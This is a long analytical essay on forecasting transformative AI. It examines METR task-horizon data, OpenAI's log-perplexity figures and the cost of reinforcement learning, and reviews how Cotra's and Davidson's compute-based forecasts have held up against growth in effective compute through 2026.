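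Naam updated his argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Predictions based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR had expected a gap of up to ten times, because the people who timed its tasks were skilled programmers but often not experts in the particular code. Naam also finds that the length of tasks on which agents succeed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than those predictions imply.

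Both findings can be right, because agents may be getting better at difficult tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on easy ones. The original METR paper argued that even a tenfold error in the measured horizons would not overturn its long-run forecast, since steady doubling soon makes up the difference. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. But adding 18 months is the right correction only if horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on tests, and the data from June to October suggest that they don't at 80% success.

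OpenAI's numbers also cast some doubt on length as the main difficulty. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour, doubling the length of a task should cut their success rate from 46% to about 21%, but it fell only to 35%. Researchers may give agents long tasks only when they expect them to succeed, which would also produce this result. Otherwise, many failures must come from something other than length, such as unclear instructions or unfamiliar code, and a longer training horizon wouldn't fix those.

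### From prediction error to useful ability

A forecaster who has used a scaling law to predict a model's error still has to judge what the model could do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, matched the two after the fact, using a measure called log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss in a scaling law:

| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test text | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
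| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached when he wrote) | Unknown, though he expects transformative ones |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error. The table therefore supports a general link between lower error and greater ability, but a forecaster can't use it to determine what level would be enough to automate science. If the important abilities need a much lower error than expected, the estimated compute requirement could be far too low. Under the Direct Approach's scaling law, each halving of the error above the minimum takes about 90 times as much compute.

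Models can also become more capable when their prediction error barely changes, so an estimate that relies only on prediction error can be too high as well as too low. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models improved a great deal in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning and other training after the prediction stage. Mint's *Explained* lists among Pachocki's own caveats that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

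Since early 2026, prediction has improved again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, with a break in February. The first falls by 0.022 a year and the second by 0.156, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the first rate and a little over five months at the second. The second line is based on less than a year of data and few models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test text is a small sample.

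How much a given fall in error means depends on the lowest error that any predictor could reach, and Pachocki says that nobody knows this minimum for OpenAI's test text. If it is 0.50, going from 0.91 to 0.76 cuts the avoidable error from 0.41 to 0.26, and the judge in the Direct Approach would need 1.6 times as much text to recognize the model. If it is 0.70, the same improvement cuts the avoidable error from 0.21 to 0.06, and the judge would need 3.5 times as much. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the published curve how close OpenAI's models are to the minimum.

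Benchmarks test abilities directly, which avoids the problem of interpreting prediction error, but their scores can depend on the software used to run the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with an interface suited to OpenAI's models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that its score fell to 62.7% when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested it with neutral software. The first score looks like strong evidence that estimates of the requirement are too high. The second is weaker evidence, though 62.7% is still far above the best score when the benchmark came out in March 2026, which was under 1%.

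Rapid gains of this sort show that models are improving, but not how close they are to transformative AI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale like a thermometer's, where each extra degree means the same increase. A higher score usually means a better model, but one extra point may reflect a tiny improvement or an enormous one. Lewis notes that on a benchmark of scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and further gains would be a bonus.

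### What reinforcement learning costs and how well it transfers

A model learning to predict text gets a training signal from every token. In reinforcement learning, the only signal may be whether a whole attempt succeeded. A pass or fail on an attempt of 100,000 tokens provides at most one bit of information, and if the model passes 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits. The model therefore learns little per FLOP from hard tasks when it still fails most attempts, which is when it has the most left to learn. It learns even less per FLOP from long tasks, because each attempt takes more compute.

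In a recent online discussion of Cotra's report, one commenter estimated that current reinforcement learning is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than learning from text. That range is too wide to use in a forecast. Counting bits also probably exaggerates the disadvantage, because knowing whether a proof is correct can be more useful than thousands of bits about its author's phrasing.

The Direct Approach leaves out the compute needed for reinforcement learning, because its scaling law covers only learning from text. If a system needed 10^32 FLOP for text prediction and 1,000 times as much for reinforcement learning, it would need about 10^35 FLOP in total. Cotra's formula accounts for this extra compute only roughly, through the training horizon.

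Developers have so far been able to scale up reinforcement learning without greatly increasing their total compute because they started from very little. Suppose a developer uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for prediction. Multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by 100 only doubles the total, but multiplying it by 100 again makes the total 50 times larger. This is why *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted that time horizons would grow more slowly once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of the compute budget. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November does not yet show this slowdown.

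The cost would matter less if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to others, since developers could then give models research judgment by training them on mathematics and code. The commenter thought the gains had proved narrower and more uneven than people expected, and the results of METR's two tests of judgment are consistent with this. OpenAI's agents also performed unevenly, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

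Checkability doesn't explain all of this unevenness. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives OpenAI's success rates from August to October as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A computer can test infrastructure code far more easily than it can judge a well-written message, so if only checkable rewards mattered, the order should be reversed. The infrastructure tasks may have been longer or harder. Still, the pattern suggests that models learn some useful skills from text and don't need a separate environment for each one.

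Evidence also suggests that uneven models can speed up research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. If the estimate is right, AI might transform research before it acquires good judgment, with people supplying the judgment until then. However, METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, where reinforcement learning works best, so progress may have sped up less on other tasks.

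### Observations that would change the estimates

Some future results would be hard to explain if the machine-learning estimates were about right:

| What the estimate depends on | Too low if | Too high if |
|---|---|---|
| Data and environments | Prediction error stops falling while compute keeps growing, or developers have to discard nearly all the text their models write | Models keep improving on text written by other models, and small teams can build good environments for open-ended work |
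| Long tasks | The compute needed rises in proportion to task length, or 80% horizons on real work stay under an hour while test horizons reach months | Models trained mainly on short tasks finish month-long projects reliably |
| Prediction error | Models reach a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70 and gain no important new abilities | Models approach the work of good scientists while experts can still easily recognize their writing |
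| Reinforcement learning | Each doubling of the horizon takes ten times more reinforcement learning, and the gains stay in mathematics and code | Training on mathematics and code also improves research judgment |

Automating software work might take less compute than forecasters expected, while automating scientific judgment might take much more. If the definition of transformative AI requires automating nearly all research work, its arrival would then depend on automating scientific judgment.

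Also, a bad result raises the compute requirement only if more compute would solve the problem. If developers had to discard 99.9% of their generated text, they could use more compute to make up for the loss, and the estimate would rise by the 2.5 OOMs in the earlier example. If no quantity of generated text taught a model anything new, the forecaster should trust the extrapolation less and give more weight to whatever she would believe without it, instead of adding OOMs.

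Progress can also slow for other reasons. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks because of safety and security concerns. A pause like that can flatten a progress curve but isn't evidence of how much compute AI requires, so forecasters should compare progress with the compute developers actually used, though they often can't. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, and Mother Jones says the company considered that evidence proprietary. Outsiders could miss several of the results in the table for the same reason.

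## What the forecasting record shows since 2020

A compute-based forecast can be wrong about how much compute transformative AI (TAI) requires, or about how quickly developers' effective compute grows towards that amount. Before TAI arrives, forecasters can measure only the growth. Cotra's 2020 report assumed far too little growth, so if her estimate of the compute required was right, her dates were much too late.

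### How fast effective compute grew

Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of her model, with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, but it grew about 10.7x. Each year, physical compute grew 3.6x and better algorithms made each FLOP 3.0 times as effective.

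Closing a gap of 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) takes 18 years at growth of 3.6x a year, and just under 10 years at 10.7x. Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computation, though they ignored that developers were also letting training runs last longer. Their big mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%.

The 3.6x figure for their expectations is hard to reproduce. The long-run trends in Cotra's report multiply to about 2.5x a year. Alexander drew his comparison from *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model. It also gives about 2.5x for the original model, compared with 12x in Epoch AI's data. Alexander's number may include the faster growth in spending that Cotra expected before 2025, or he may have repeated the figure for physical compute by mistake. At 2.5x a year,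 the same 10 orders of magnitude would take 25 years, so the forecasting error was probably larger than he suggests.

A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. It starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in mid-2020, keeps growth constant, and finds when effective compute would reach four of Cotra's estimates:

| Requirement, FLOP with 2020 algorithms | At 2.5x a year | At 3.6x a year | At 10.7x a year |
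|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 10^31 | 2039 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10^34 | 2048 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon, 10^38 | 2057 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution anchor, 10^41 | 2065 | 2052 | 2038 |

With growth of 2.5x a year, the medium-horizon estimate gives 2048, close to the median of 2052 from Cotra's full model. With growth of 10.7x, it gives 2031. Faster growth also makes disagreements about the compute requirement less important, because the gap between the short-horizon and evolution dates shrinks from 26 years to 10.

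Growth that fast probably can't last long enough to reach the bottom of the last column. At that rate, the largest training run would need about 10^33 physical FLOP by 2038. Crox expects energy supply to become a serious obstacle at about 10^29 FLOP, data and chip production at about 10^30, and communication within data centres at about 10^31. He thinks spending can keep its current pace only until around 2030, when the data centres for each new generation of models would cost a leading company close to $1 trillion.

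His central scenario therefore slows growth to about 5.6x a year by the early 2030s, when each tenfold increase takes 16 months instead of 12. In his conservative scenario, growth falls to about 2.25x a year, slower than Cotra assumed, and each tenfold increase takes almost three years. A forecaster who expects a very high compute requirement can accept all the recent data and still expect transformative AI to arrive late.

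In the comments on his retrospective, Alexander guessed that a collapse in AI investment would delay progress by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would carry on. A reader on Astral Codex Ten replied that nobody would then build new chip factories, so the amount of computing power added each year would stop growing. If the largest training run stayed the same size and algorithms kept improving 3x a year, a remaining gap of 5 orders of magnitude would take more than 10 years to close, instead of about five.

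### Why Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image-recognition system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Paul Christiano also summarized for her an older review of six fields, in which the halving time ranged from 13 to 36 months.

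She then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, because researchers had been able to work directly on image-recognition scores, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in language, vision and movement. She expected many readers to disagree with the longer halving time, and some to shorten it instead.

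Her caution explains only part of the error. A 16-month halving time means algorithms improve about 1.7x a year, compared with about 1.3x for a halving time of two and a half years. If she had used 16 months unchanged, total growth would have been about 3.1x a year, and the medium-horizon date in the table would have moved from 2048 to 2043. Epoch AI's estimate of 3x a year for algorithms alone implies a halving time of less than eight months.

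Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the task's difficulty. Matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to do it with less compute. There was much more room for improvement in the most advanced models.

Two critics identified Cotra's treatment of algorithmic progress as a weak point before there was enough data to test it. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong inputs and gave algorithmic progress as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing two years after the report, correctly guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than she assumed. He also objected that she used single fixed values for some growth rates instead of ranges. Partly because of those fixed values, her model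 gave less than a 10% chance that AI would arrive as early as today's typical median forecast.

Epoch AI's 3x estimate is also imprecise. Its researchers had few data points, combined results from different tests, and couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data. In December 2025, Epoch AI put algorithmic progress at about 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. It also estimates that physical training compute for leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. If compute keeps growing at that rate, a 10-OOM gap would take about seven years to close at the central estimate of algorithmic progress, 14 if algorithms did not improve, and four if they improved 50x a year.

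Matching an existing result costs much less than producing it first. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the level. But these figures cover the use of finished models, and cheaper hardware accounts for part of the drop. A forecaster who used them as the rate of algorithmic progress in training would probably expect transformative AI far too soon.

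The size of an algorithmic gain can also depend on how much compute a developer uses. David Schneider-Joseph, who advised Crox, gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. It outperforms older designs at today's scale but does worse at small scale, so comparing small models would understate its benefit. Other improvements, such as changes to training settings, may help one model but not the next. *Takeoff speeds update* lists both problems, which bias the estimate in opposite directions.

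If many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, developers can't count on algorithms to keep improving when they stop building bigger computers. Without bigger computers, closing a gap of five orders of magnitude would then take longer than the 10 years calculated above.

### Two changes behind the 2030 forecast

Alexander says that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox replaces its growth rates with Epoch AI's. Crox's own text attributes the change to two revisions, one to the growth rate and one to the requirement:

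| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox's figure of about 2030 summarizes several scenarios, with dates from 2026 to 2035. Correcting only the growth rate brings the date forward by about five years. Using the lower requirement brings it forward by eight years if Crox makes that change first, and by six if he makes it second. The retrospective therefore overstates the effect of the growth correction, because more than half of the total change comes from a new estimate of the requirement.

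Unlike Cotra's model, Davidson's includes AI's contribution to research before full automation. In his model, systems that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks already speed up work on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and better systems arrive sooner. In Crox's updated version, the effective compute of the largest models grows by about 10 orders of magnitude in 2028 and 2029. He calculates that this feedback brings full automation forward by only a year or two, because most of the speedup comes after AI can already do nearly everything.

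He derived the lower requirement as follows:

1. The leading models of late 2024 had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, measured in 2022 terms.
2. They could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, weighted by economic value.
3. In Davidson's model, going from 1% automation to 100% takes 6 OOMs, so going from 2.5% to 100% takes about 5.3.
4. Full automation therefore requires about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, compared with 10^36 in the original model.

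The 2.5% and the 6 OOMs are both judgments. Crox cites METR tests in which models did as well on research engineering problems as people who had worked on them for about four hours, but he admits that the percentage is hard to establish from data. Davidson based the 6 OOMs on seven considerations, including how animal behaviour changes with brain size. If the models could automate only 1% of tasks and the full range were 8 OOMs, the requirement would be 10^35 FLOP.

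Some of Crox's shorter-term predictions can already be checked. He expected leading AI companies' revenue to grow three- to tenfold during 2025. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost sevenfold, to $30.5 billion, though a different baseline would make it nearer fivefold. Crox's aggressive scenario, in which AI can automate all tasks by the end of 2026, has been less accurate so far. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed about two-thirds of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

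In her 2022 update, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI (TAI) from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had also lowered her requirement for a transformative model. When she wrote the original report, she imagined that such a model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022, she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research. If that made AI research ten times faster, an AI scientist that people would have needed ten years to build would take one year.

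She also thought AI research suited models trained on short tasks. She had expected transformative AI to need long, expensive training in how to learn new skills, but now thought this training could come later, with AI doing much of the work.

One reader objected that researchers often have to wait for computers, so automating their work would speed up the field by much less than ten times. The reader noted that researchers had mostly used simple, familiar methods with enormous amounts of compute on two of the benchmarks where AI had recently beaten forecasts. If that is typical, automating AI research is a less useful milestone than Cotra thought, and her original, higher requirement may be closer to what transformative AI needs.

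### Whether the anchors held

Alexander thinks the record supports Cotra's way of estimating how much compute AI will require. AI has improved mainly through more compute, forecasters can express better algorithms as a multiple of compute, and her anchors seem to him to match how far AI has come and has left to go. On this view, the model was good, but one bad input made its forecast inaccurate.

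A critic of the retrospective replied that AI progress had instead sped up because developers found that models give better answers if they first work through a problem at length, which uses more compute each time a model is run. The critic noted that successive GPT models had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the last, but GPT-5 used no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from this extra inference-time computation. Cotra had relied on trends in training, and the critic considered the shift to inference exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky had expected to disrupt those trends.

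Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) similarly suggests that GPT-5's text-prediction stage was probably not much better than its predecessors', and that OpenAI may have found reinforcement learning a better use of extra compute. The small change in text-prediction error between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 fits this account. The error has fallen faster since early 2026, which suggests that training with more compute on text prediction still works too.

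A defender of Cotra answered that inference-time computation had provided about two years of progress almost for free but could not continue to do so. Developers pay for training once and spread the cost over every use, but they pay for longer reasoning each time. Suppose a model does a job for $1 that a person would do for $100. Using 100 times more computation per answer would eliminate the saving, whereas the cost of 100 times more training might be small per answer when spread over a billion answers.

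That limits how far inference-time computation can replace training for ordinary work, but less so for research, where a company might spend thousands of times a scientist's wage on a discovery it could not get otherwise. If developers can trade training against reasoning time, the compute requirement also becomes harder to define, because the training FLOP that TAI needs depends on how much they are willing to spend on running it.

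Whether this vindicates Yudkowsky depends on how large a change he had in mind. Alexander thought he meant one that couldn't be expressed as a multiple of compute, and reasoning models are still large neural networks trained in familiar ways. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive earlier than Cotra estimated because researchers would look for more efficient methods, and they found one, inference-time computation. Forecasts have since moved towards his view on dates, but that isn't evidence for his claim that the anchors were uninformative.

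Another reader wondered whether social pressure had influenced Cotra's result, and whether she might have offset faster algorithmic progress by changing other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose a different rate because only one study suited to her method existed at the time. The reader pointed to her 2022 update, in which she made about five changes that brought TAI closer without simply raising the rate of algorithmic progress. Those changes show that the model could be adjusted, but that would be just as true if she had chosen her inputs honestly.

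Schneider-Joseph objected to the requirement itself, as Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that AI models would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons don't depend on the algorithms of 2020, so they would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

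Not knowing which year's algorithms an estimate describes matters more now that algorithmic progress looks faster. Twenty years of progress lowers the compute requirement by about 2.4 orders of magnitude at Cotra's rate, but by 9.5 at 3x a year. A forecaster who doesn't know the year could therefore be wrong by more than the gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors. This objection applies only to part of Cotra's calculation, because she estimated the amount of training data from measurements of machine-learning systems of the time.

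Measuring the growth rate doesn't show which compute requirement was right. In the table of dates above, growth of 10.7x a year puts the medium-horizon estimate at 2031 and the long-horizon estimate at 2035, though their requirements differ by 3.5 orders of magnitude. Both dates fall within the range forecasters now consider plausible, from the late 2020s to the 2040s. When Alexander says the corrected model matches current expectations, he is comparing it with other forecasts, which may rely on similar data and contain similar mistakes.

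Until TAI arrives, evidence can rule out only compute requirements that developers have already passed. If algorithms improve faster, developers have passed more of them. Adjusted for five years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At the rate Cotra assumed, it would be equivalent to only about 2 × 10^27. Faster progress therefore brings high requirements closer, but it also counts against low ones, including her lifetime anchor of about 10^27. Her short-horizon estimate of 10^31 is still about 100 times Grok 4's adjusted compute, so it remains untested.

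Alexander thinks METR's results have already ruled out the shortest horizon, because AI can do tasks that take people seconds and hasn't transformed the economy. But METR measures how long tasks take people, while Cotra's horizons describe how models are trained, and a model trained with a short horizon may be able to finish long tasks. If so, better results on METR's tests make the short-horizon estimate more plausible.

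### Forecasts in 2026

In 2026, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, moved his date by a similar amount.

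The project still uses effective compute, but no longer relies on the brain or evolution to estimate how much an automated coder needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes two ways to estimate this from existing systems, one based on how much AI speeds up research and the other on AI companies' revenue. The forecasters run their model separately with each and combine the results. Like Crox's 2.5%, these inputs describe AI that people already use, so forecasters can update them every few months. They still have to assume how much more compute it will take to get from today's usefulness to full automation.

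In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. Some other forecasters thought 10% was a little high. After a few more weeks of results, Cotra felt it was about right again, and thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years than by the end of 2026. She did not give a new median date for transformative AI. She doubted that AI had good enough research judgment, but no longer saw a solid trend that would rule out automation soon.

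Ajeya Cotra's short-term record gives some idea of how much to trust her forecasts. For 2025, she overestimated AI progress on nearly every benchmark and greatly underestimated AI revenue. She soon concluded that her 2026 forecast had underestimated progress in software engineering. Because she has erred in both directions, there's no simple correction to apply to her next forecast.

A survey of experts gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median estimate of an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of its expert panel will agree AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) in 2047. Both dates would be later if they allowed for the chance that it doesn't happen this century.

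The gap is partly due to the groups forecasting different things. The Institute's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date is only for software engineering. Both forecasts could be right if programming is automated first and jobs that depend on judgment or personal trust take another 20 years. But so long a delay would be hard to explain if automated programmers also speed up the rest of AI research, as they do in Davidson's model.
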